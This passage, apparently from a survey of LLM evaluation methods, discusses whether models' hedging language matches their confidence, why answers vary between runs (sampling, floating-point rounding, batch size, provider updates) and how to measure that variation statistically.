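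Both studies score hedges by what they mean to people. But a model could use "perhaps" consistently in its own way, and a user who knew the pattern could still learn from it. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such patterns in 13 models. They again used repeated answers to measure each model's confidence, then averaged it over the sentences that contained a given hedge. They then tested how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

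For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on average for questions from the same dataset, but by 0.26 for questions from a different one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12. However, its hedges all had nearly the same average confidence (their standard deviation was 8% of the mean), so a reader could learn little from whether it wrote "perhaps" or "probably".

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this agreement came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

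Overconfident wording is harder to detect in reasoning models because they write out long working before they answer. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) rated how decisive each step in that working sounded. They then estimated the model's confidence from its internal activations, from its token probabilities, and by generating the step again ten times. Over whole pieces of working, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities but only 0.10 with confidence from repetition. Whether the wording appears to match the model's confidence can therefore depend on which estimate is used.

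The average scores for DeepSeek-R1-8B ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the estimate. Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence that a model actually uses, and when that range is narrow, a model can score very well even if its tone never varies. The scores are therefore not evidence of progress since 2025.

They also compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long worked solutions. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence, measured from its internal activations, rose from 0.84 to 0.89. The trained version's answers contained more hesitation and self-correction, so a tester who only counted hedges or rated the tone would have wrongly concluded that the model had become less confident.

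### What readers make of the wording

A decisiveness score is supposed to be the probability that a reader would give a claim, but different readers may give the same claim different probabilities. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence a phrase might express. For the English phrases, which ran from very unsure to very sure, the average range was 39% to 61%. The researchers therefore represent each phrase by a probability distribution instead of a single number.

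The real disagreement is probably wider, because the researchers used an attention check that excluded anyone who gave a minimum below 40% for a high-certainty phrase or a maximum above 60% for a low-certainty one. Some of those people may have been careless, but others may have understood the phrases differently.

Even professionals disagree about what common words in their own field mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, members of the public took "likely" to mean anything from below 10% to 100%. Of 19 avalanche forecasters, ten put it at 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. This may be because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche already seems high. If so, readers may take a chatbot's "likely" to mean a different probability in an answer about avalanches than in one about opening dates.

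Readers' trust in an answer also depends on features other than hedging, such as length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to UC Irvine, 2025) reports two experiments in which people read a model's answer with an explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Each of the 301 participants took part in one experiment. Those who read the models' normal explanations tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers. The others read versions with three levels of confidence and three lengths. They trusted answers more when the wording was firmer or the explanation was longer, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate.

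The overestimate may be smaller in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Participants who expected a model's usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated it here. This doesn't affect the finding about length, which comes from comparing versions of the same explanations. The researchers also found that matching the wording to the model's confidence made people's estimates more accurate and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

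Later experiments give a mixed picture of explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of the questions right alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI system's answer. Adding an explanation did not improve accuracy further, although confidence had risen over the course of the task. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), by contrast, people were about equally confident in their decisions with either of two kinds of explanation or with none. The AI system's certainty made a small but statistically clear difference. Average confidence on a seven-point scale was about 5.9 when the system was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not.

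### Three mismatches

An answer can sound surer than its accuracy justifies, surer than the model's own repeated answers justify, or surer than the source it cites. Researchers call all of these overconfidence, but an answer can pass one test and fail another. Suppose a chatbot writes:

"The barrier is 240 metres long, according to the council's leaflet. It reduced flood damage in the harbour district, as Tebbutt showed. The council replaced the gates in 2015, according to its notice."

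Suppose also that later records confirm that damage fell in the harbour district. When asked again, the chatbot always repeats the first two claims, but half the time it gives a different year for the gates.

| Flat statement | Against accuracy | Against repeated answers | Against the cited source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 metres long | Fails: the length is 204 metres | Passes | Passes: the leaflet gives 240 |
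| Reduced harbour damage | Passes | Passes | Fails: Tebbutt wrote "may have reduced" |
| Gates replaced in 2015 | Passes | Fails: half the answers disagree | Passes: the notice gives 2015 |

(The first column is a simplification, since calibration can't be judged from a single statement.)

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that developers should aim to match a model's wording to how consistently it repeats an answer. They define "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. They call an error that the model would repeat an "honest mistake", which only better knowledge can correct. They choose this target because a model may be unable to tell whether 240 metres is true, but already contains information about how likely it is to repeat that answer. This is a sensible target for a developer,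 but an engineer ordering steel will read "I am confident" as a statement about the barrier, and an honest mistake will cost as much as any other.

Methods designed to bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy can make its hedges a worse match for its own uncertainty. Liu and colleagues tried three such methods and used cMFG scores to measure how well hedges matched uncertainty. Two methods lowered the scores from between 0.51 and 0.62 to below 0.30, while the third left them between 0.47 and 0.69. A low calibration error (ECE) therefore doesn't show that a model's hedges follow its own uncertainty.

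Word lists, tone ratings, DeepTRACE's rule and repeated answers do not measure the tone of the cited source. To compare a claim's tone with its source's, a tester would have to rate both, or use a rule like NIST's that "suggests" must not become "proves". Readers are unlikely to make this comparison themselves. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experimental evidence that citations can increase trust even when they give a claim only weak support.

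## Why does the same request get different answers?

Researchers can use repeated answers to measure a model's confidence only because those answers differ. Much of the variation is intentional, since the software draws tokens at random. But answers still vary after an evaluator turns the randomness off, because of how computers round numbers, how providers share machines among users, and what changes around the model between requests.

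### Sampling

The software draws a token by generating a random number between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of the barrier's opening year, the probabilities are 0.6 for "1987", 0.3 for "1978" and 0.1 for "1990". A number below 0.6 produces "1987", a number from 0.6 to 0.9 produces "1978", and a higher one produces "1990". The chance that two runs give the same year is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so they will disagree slightly more often than not. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of agreement rises to 0.65, and at temperature zero it should be 1.

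The numbers only look random, because a formula generates them from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so in principle an evaluator can get identical texts at any temperature by reusing the seed.

Some providers don't offer these controls. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, written for customers who use the model through OpenRouter. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) describe a provider that rejects a temperature of zero and accepts only 0.6.

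### Rounding at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but runs can still differ because the tokens' scores change slightly. Computers store decimals with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total.

Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 10.0 and four terms of 0.04 to get the score for "1987". If it starts with 10.0, each addition gives 10.04, which rounds back to 10.0, so the total is 10.0. If it adds the small terms first, it gets 0.16, and the total of 10.16 rounds to 10.2. If "1978" has a score of 10.1, it wins only when the computer starts with 10.0.

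Language models add up thousands of terms for each token, often in a 16-bit format called BF16 that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two runs of a model that were identical up to a certain word. In one run, the next word had a 49.75% probability of being "know" and 43.91% of being "have". In the other, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once two runs pick different words, the model continues from different text in each, so a tiny rounding error can lead to a different argument or answer.

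### How other users' requests affect an answer

Rounding alone can't explain the different answers, because a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab checked this by repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, and got results that were identical to the last bit. Something must therefore change the order of the additions between requests.

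In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified varying batch size as the main cause. A provider's server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. Each GPU core can compute a whole sum alone when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a sum between them and combine the parts at the end. In the example above, one core might hold the 10.0 while another adds up the four small terms, which changes the total from 10.0 to 10.2. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an answer can change because of other users' requests.

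To measure the effect, the company prompted a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city, so the number of distinct texts is a poor measure of how often the facts changed.

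The company then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 texts were identical, which is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation on that server. The new kernels are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some improvements to the kernels.

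Batch-invariant kernels that give identical results on one server can still give different results on another type of GPU, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which proposes stricter arithmetic to remove that difference. Zhu and Zhang also found differences when they ran an open model on such kernels and repeatedly asked it to rank ten items. About 99% of the repeated rankings matched exactly on a quiet server, but only 89% did with eight other streams of requests running. They tested one model on one set-up and didn't find the cause, so the result may not be typical. Even so, it is a reason for evaluators to test the kernels under load before relying on them.

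### How far accuracy and length moved

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Yuan and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, measured how much such differences affect test scores. They ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They tested each set-up in three number formats: BF16 (16 bits), FP16 (also 16 bits, but slightly more precise) and FP32 (about seven significant digits).

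The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy is in percentage points and length in tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 |
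| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 |

The largest of these figures appears in the paper's summary as "up to 9% variation in accuracy", which is easy to misread. The 9.2 is a standard deviation, so the best and worst set-ups must have been at least 17 points apart. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a much larger set, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

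FP32 removed all variation in accuracy and answer length on AIME'24. On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. But FP32 doubles the memory and time a model needs, so few providers are likely to use it for ordinary requests.

Rounding errors affect reasoning models more because these models write much longer texts, which gives an error more chances to change a token, and because their two most likely tokens often have almost the same probability. The difference in length is partly due to the test, though. The researchers let the reasoning models write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, so the others' lengths could not have varied by 9,000 tokens.

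### Changes outside the calculation

A chatbot's web search might find the Carrow Sands council's notice about the new gates on Monday but miss it on Tuesday because the council's website is down. The model then continues from different text, so its answer may change even if every calculation is repeatable. The same can happen when a database or another tool responds too slowly. An evaluator who saves only the final answers can't tell whether a change came from one of these failures or from random sampling.

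Providers also change their systems. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises that a model requested by its full identifier will keep the same weights, the numbers it learned in training. But it warns that it may change the software around the model, such as the safety classifiers and the sampling code, which occasionally alters the model's behaviour slightly. Some older short names, such as "claude-sonnet-4-5", point to the latest dated version, so the same name can lead to a different model later.

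People who use a chat website have even less control. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same political questions to five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days and found three changes in the services:

- Mistral's chatbot moved to a new system in late September. Its comments on presidential actions grew from about 31 characters to 90, and its average confidence in its scores fell from 4.1 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. The main visible sign was a renamed menu option.
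- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 as the end of its training data instead of January. Its comments were 16% longer on those days.
- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores, then returned to normal. Vasilyev found no documented change that explains this.

Vasilyev acknowledges that the self-reported training date is weak evidence of which model was running, but the comments changed on the same days, so a switch between models is plausible.

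A fixed seed can't protect against such changes, and providers don't promise that it will. When OpenAI introduced its seed setting, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) offered "(mostly) consistent outputs". OpenAI's *Advanced usage* now describes the setting as "some control towards deterministic outputs". Even a rounding error can change the output. If the seed produces the number 0.595 and a rounding error lowers the probability of "1987" from 0.60 to 0.59, the same number selects "1978" instead of "1987".

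OpenAI also introduced a code called the system fingerprint, which changes when the company alters its systems. In tests by Zhu and Zhang, the fingerprint didn't predict whether answers would stay the same. OpenAI's service returned 19 different fingerprints in one day, and answers with the same fingerprint matched no more often than answers with different ones. DeepSeek's fingerprint never changed, but about 12% of its repeated rankings changed. Two other providers returned no fingerprint.

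### Telling drift from noise

Drift is a change in a system's behaviour over time, as opposed to the noise between runs made at about the same time. Consider two invented series of test scores:

| | Monday, run 1 | Monday, run 2 | Tuesday, run 1 | Tuesday, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 70 | 76 | 76 | 70 |
| System B | 70 | 71 | 76 | 75 |

An evaluator who tests each system once a day sees both rise from 70 to 76. The second runs show that System A varies just as much within a single day, while System B may really have changed.

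*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) is a set of about 100 short tests designed to run every day, with tasks such as decoding ciphers and counting clothes in a photograph. The models can't search the web, so changing search results can't affect their scores. From 17 to 31 August 2026, the scores of all 16 models fluctuated, but none consistently rose or fell. Some rankings also changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lost to it on 23 and 26 August.

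Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may improve and get worse after release, but they can't establish this from their data because they ran each model at most once a day. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 73% and GPT-5.5 averaged 72%. Changing a single answer in a group of ten tests moves the overall score by 0.9 points, so ordinary noise could easily reverse their ranking.

In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell between 26 and 27 July, which could reflect drift or chance. OpenAI announced on 29 July that it had altered the model after release. But the score on 26 July was the model's highest of the trial, so a fall the next day was likely even if the model had not changed. Several runs on each of those days would have shown whether the fall was unusual.

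Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 ranking requests to one model five times a day on two days. The typical share of identical rankings was 80.5% for runs on the same day and 80.0% for runs on different days, so waiting a day added almost no variation. They found the same pattern at four providers and in a second round over five days, although the model was noticeably less stable on one of those days.

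Even running a test twice a day can mislead if something else changes overnight. Vasilyev shuffled the list of questions each night and kept the order fixed during the day. The chatbots he tested gave scores that differed more between consecutive days than within a day. He thinks the new question order, rather than drift, caused most of that jump. Over the next 24 days the differences grew only slowly, except for Mistral's.

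Running a test at the same hour every day, as GardenBench does, could also hide changes within the day. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. They found no long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the average scores. They suspect that providers save computing power at busy times, though they had no data on server load. The result comes from one problem and one model, and chance alone would typically move an average of ten answers by about 0.08 on their scale from 0 to 1. The rhythms need confirmation, but spreading runs over the day and the week is a simple precaution.

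### What an evaluator can control

How much of the variation an evaluator can remove depends mainly on who runs the model:

| Cause | On the evaluator's own server | Through a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Set the temperature to zero or fix the seed | The same, if the provider allows it |
| Rounding | Keep the same GPUs and number format, or use FP32 | Cannot control |
| Batch size | Use batch-invariant kernels and test them under load | Cannot control; record the time of each request |
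| Model updates | Keep copies of the weights and software | Request a fixed version; record the model name and fingerprint returned |
| Search results and tools | Save the results and reuse them | Save whatever the service shows |

Removing variation makes a result easier to reproduce but can make it less representative. Suppose a fixed seed produces the number 0.95 when the model is about to write the barrier's opening year. Every run will then give "1990", an answer the model would otherwise give only one time in ten. Even a thousand repeats would not show that the model usually gives another year. Temperature zero hides variation too, since it always gives "1987" here, while four in ten users at a temperature of 1 would see a different year.

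A fixed seed is useful for tracking down a bug or checking a colleague's result. To estimate what users will see, an evaluator should vary the seed and use the same temperature as the users. Yuan and colleagues likewise recommend doing several runs with random sampling and reporting the average accuracy, average answer length and error bars. If an evaluator makes only one run at temperature zero, they recommend 32-bit floating-point precision (FP32).

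## How is variation between runs quantified, and how many runs are enough?

A test score can hold steady from run to run even when individual answers change, so variation in scores and variation in answers need different measures. Repeated runs can provide both. Someone choosing between models wants to know how much the score varies, while someone with a single question wants to know whether the model would give the same answer tomorrow.

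Take two invented models that both average 60% on a test of 100 questions. The steady model gets the same 60 questions right in every run. The erratic model has a 60% chance of getting each question right, every time. An evaluator who runs the test five times should expect these results:

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| Questions right in all five runs | 60% | 8% |
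| Questions right in at least one run | 60% | 99% |
| Standard deviation of the score between runs | 0 | 4.9 points |

For the erratic model, the 8% is 0.6^5 and the 99% is 1 − 0.4^5. Its score moves by only about five points because lucky and unlucky answers largely cancel out over 100 questions. On a test of 10,000 questions, the score would move by about half a point, but individual answers would be just as unreliable.

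### Agreement rates

The total agreement rate is the share of questions on which all runs agree. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, compute it once for the raw text, which must match character by character, and once for the extracted answer, so that "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as the same. They gave five models from 2023 and 2024 eight multiple-choice tasks of 100 to 282 questions, and ran each task ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed. These are some of GPT-4o's results when the prompt included a few solved examples:

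| Task | Same text in all runs | Same answer in all runs | Right in every run | Median accuracy | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 74.5% | 89.0% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 69.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the college mathematics questions, even under settings that most users would expect to remove variation. Agreement tended to be lower on tasks with longer answers.

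*Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy variations of "up to 15%" and a gap of "up to 70%". The first figure is the difference, in percentage points, between the best and worst of ten actual runs. The second is the gap between the share of questions a model got right at least once and the share it got right every time. On college mathematics, Mixtral got 75% of questions right at least once and 3% right every time, but its median score was 31.5%, and no actual run came near either extreme.

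Even a 15-point gap is less surprising on tests this small. If 50 of 100 answers are each equally likely to be right or wrong on any run, the score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and the best and worst of ten runs will typically differ by about 11 points. The gap also grows with the number of runs, so a gap from ten runs isn't comparable with one from three.

Total agreement depends on the number of runs too. If the erratic model always gives the same wrong answer when it is wrong, two runs will agree on 52% of the questions, three runs on 28% and ten runs on only 0.6%. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, recommend reporting the share of pairs of runs that disagree, because its expected value does not depend on the number of runs. In one of their experiments, a small model placed medical orders in 20 tasks, with five runs of each. Its orders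 differed between at least two runs in half of the tasks, but only 29% of the pairs of runs disagreed.

### pass@k and pass^k

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has perfect agreement. Two other measures take correctness into account: pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If c of n runs were right on a question, the standard estimates are

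pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six right answers in ten runs, there are 120 ways to choose three runs. All three are right in 20 of them and all three are wrong in 4, so pass^3 is 20/120 = 17% and pass@3 is 116/120 = 97%. The evaluator then averages over the questions.

The order of these steps matters. An evaluator who starts from the average score of 60% and computes 0.6^5 will get 8% for both invented models, but the correct figure for the steady one is 60%. Even for a single question, raising the observed success rate to the power k gives a result that is too high on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

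pass@k is useful when something can pick out the right attempt, as when a programmer runs tests on five versions of a program. A resident who gets five different lengths for the Carrow Sands barrier can't tell which is right, so pass^k is closer to what that person needs.

The measures can also show what training has changed. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after extra training on business tasks. The share of tasks solved per attempt rose by 4 to 15 points in all five areas, but pass@20 barely changed. The extra training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

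### Comparing whole reports

Long answers almost never match word for word, so evaluators can list the claims in each and compute the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of claims in both answers divided by the number of distinct claims in either. Suppose one run says that a barrier opened in 1987, is 240 metres long and got new gates in 2015. Another run gives the same opening year and length but doesn't mention the gates, and adds that the barrier closes before storm surges. The runs share two of four distinct claims, an overlap of 0.5. The overlap would also be 0.5 if the second run had dated the new gates to 2012 instead of mentioning storm surges, so the measure doesn't distinguish an omission from a contradiction.

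Pykälä and Kaski (2026) applied the same formula to names and links instead of claims in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*. On 27 April 2026 they sent the same cybersecurity request to Google's deep research agent ten times. The median overlap between two reports was 0.12 for the organisations, products and other things they named, and just over 0.01 for the links they cited. Each report had about 160 names and 79 links, and two reports typically shared about 35 names and one or two links.

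The result comes from a single request, and the researchers didn't fully check the models that extracted and merged the names. They also couldn't separate changes in the search results from changes in the writing. Two different links may support the same claim, so a change in sources doesn't necessarily mean the evidence changed. But *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), an earlier comparison of research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had a similar result. Each tool was run three times, and about 70% of the references changed between two runs of even the most consistent one.

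### How much do agents vary?

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 set-ups of coding agents ten times each on 500 reported software faults, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same set-up were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

The results on single tasks were much less stable. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks in an average run, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 only 15.5%. The stronger Devstral 2 averaged 63.5%, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. (The paper's summary gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between the best and worst cases. That is actually the largest gap between pass@1 and pass@5, and DeepSWE-preview's pass@5 and pass^5 are already 37.4 points apart.)

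Other tests of agents show similar instability. For the web agents in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), pass@3 often exceeded pass^3 by more than 20 points. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, a further run on the same problem succeeded 70% of the time if the agent's first run had succeeded and 6% of the time if it had failed.

An agent can reach different conclusions from the same data. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents simulated monthly investment returns and asked whether they could forecast the returns better than the historical average does. Each agent analysed 40 datasets three times. Half of the datasets contained a real signal.

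| Agent | All three runs agree, no signal | All three runs agree, real signal | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | not given |

Each agreement rate is based on 20 datasets, so the differences between the three commercial agents could easily be due to chance. An observed rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate from about 64% to 95%. Consistent conclusions can also be wrong. In a larger set of 110 datasets without a signal, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that it could beat the average in 34% of them.

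How much agents vary also depends on which part of their work the evaluator compares. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks at a temperature of 1. The order in which the agents used their tools had an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average for the details they entered into the tools was 0.69. Fewer than 5% of the final texts matched exactly. When the order of tools was stable, 90% of the runs were correct, compared with 61% when it was not. Differences in the details had no clear relation to correctness, so many of them were probably harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

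Bellibatlu and colleagues tested two small open models in a simulated medical record system and showed that a stable score can hide different failures. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama 3.1 8B placed at least one order in 43 of 50 tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed between the five runs. In 28 of them it entered a different code, value or dose, which can matter a great deal in medicine. The pass/fail result still stayed the same in 22 of the 43 tasks, almost always because every run failed. The study found no task in which a model passed every run while placing different orders.

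Some agents vary much less between runs. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent that operates a computer got identical scores in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to reproduce the tables in 20 social science papers. Over three runs, the grades for more than 80% of the tables varied by at most one step. That figure excludes failing grades, so a table that an agent reproduced once and failed to reproduce twice could still look stable.

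Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for a trend among 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and calculated

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. Consistency remained low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both of the tests used, although accuracy had risen.

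Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model varies more because it has more ways to attempt a task. The formula may also contribute, because an agent that fails a task every time gets the maximum consistency score. The formula also overstates consistency when there are few runs. An agent whose true success rate is 50% should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average.

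### Where the uncertainty in a score comes from

A standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one. To calculate it, an evaluator must first decide what the true average refers to: these particular questions, or all the questions of the same kind that the test might have contained. For the wider aim, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) has two parts. With Q questions and R runs of each,

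variance = B / Q + W / (Q × R)

B is the variance between questions in the chance of a right answer. W is the variance within questions, which is the average of p(1 − p) across questions, where p is the chance of a right answer on a given question. If only the questions in the test matter, the B term drops out.

The steady model has B = 0.24 and W = 0, because its chance is 1 on 60 questions and 0 on the other 40. For the erratic model it is the reverse, B = 0 and W = 0.24. The standard errors on 100 questions are:

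| What the score should describe | Steady, 1 run | Steady, 5 runs | Erratic, 1 run | Erratic, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These 100 questions | 0 | 0 | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| All questions of this kind | 4.9 points | 4.9 points | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |

An evaluator learns nothing new about the steady model's average by repeating the test. A common mistake is to treat the repeats as extra questions. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and an average score of 48%. The correct standard error for tasks of that kind was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 results as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of that.

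When each answer is scored as right or wrong, B and W add up to a(1 − a), where a is the average score. A single run therefore gives their total, but repeated runs are needed to separate them. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% on 500 tasks, so the total standard error of one run is about 2.1 points. The standard deviation between its runs was 1.5 points, which accounts for about half of the variance. The other half comes from the choice of tasks, and repeating the runs would not reduce it.

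### More questions or more runs?

Doubling the number of questions halves both parts of the variance, while doubling the number of runs halves only the part that comes from variation between runs. For a fixed number of answers, new questions therefore reduce the standard error at least as much as repeats do. Asking 500 questions once each gives a standard error of 2.2 points for either model. Asking 100 questions five times each also produces 500 answers, but the standard error is 2.2 points for the erratic model and 4.9 for the steady one.

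New questions cost money, however. Suppose that writing and checking one costs as much as c answers. The total cost is then Q × (c + R), and the variance for a given total is lowest when (B + W/R) × (c + R) is smallest. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives

R = √(c × W / B)

If the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, the variance between questions (B) is 1/12 and the average variance between runs of the same question (W) is 1/6, so W/B is 2. If a question costs eight times as much as an answer, the best number of runs per question is √(8 × 2) = 4. If questions cost almost nothing, it is best to ask each one once.

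The formula assumes that the questions are drawn independently from the kind of question the evaluator cares about. Ten questions about the same leaflet provide less information than ten about different towns. If the selection is unrepresentative, adding more questions or runs will not correct it.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Repeated runs are more valuable when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions. Both models tend to do badly on the same questions, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels much of the variance between questions, but not the variance between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variance between runs usually made up most of what remained.

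Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the evaluator runs each model once and compares only their overall scores, the difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Either averaging over many runs or comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

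If the comparison concerns only the tasks in the test, the number of runs follows from the standard deviation s between runs and the difference d that the evaluator wants to detect:

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)² ≈ 15.7 × (s / d)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The next table, from Bjarnason and colleagues, has rows for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations among their 12 set-ups.

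| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 points | 8 runs | 2 runs | 1 run |
| 1.5 points | 36 runs | 9 runs | 2 runs |
| 1.8 points | 51 runs | 13 runs | 3 runs |

One or two runs are enough only if the evaluator already knows the standard deviation from another source, because so few runs can't give a usable estimate of it. Even 36 runs would show only which agent is better at these 500 tasks.

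Many published rankings are based on very few runs. *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a test of 107 planning and scheduling problems, ran one of 14 agents three times and the others once. Kimi K2.6 passed 27.1% of the problems and DeepSeek V4 Flash 26.2%, a difference of one problem.

Showing that a model is reliable on a single question takes far more runs than most studies do. A model with a 55% chance of being right will get five out of five about one time in twenty, so five right answers in a row show with 95% confidence only that the chance is above about 55%. To show with the same confidence that the chance is above 95%, an evaluator needs 59 right answers in a row. Evaluators therefore usually report pass^k or agreement averaged over many questions, which five runs can estimate reasonably well.

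### When one run is enough

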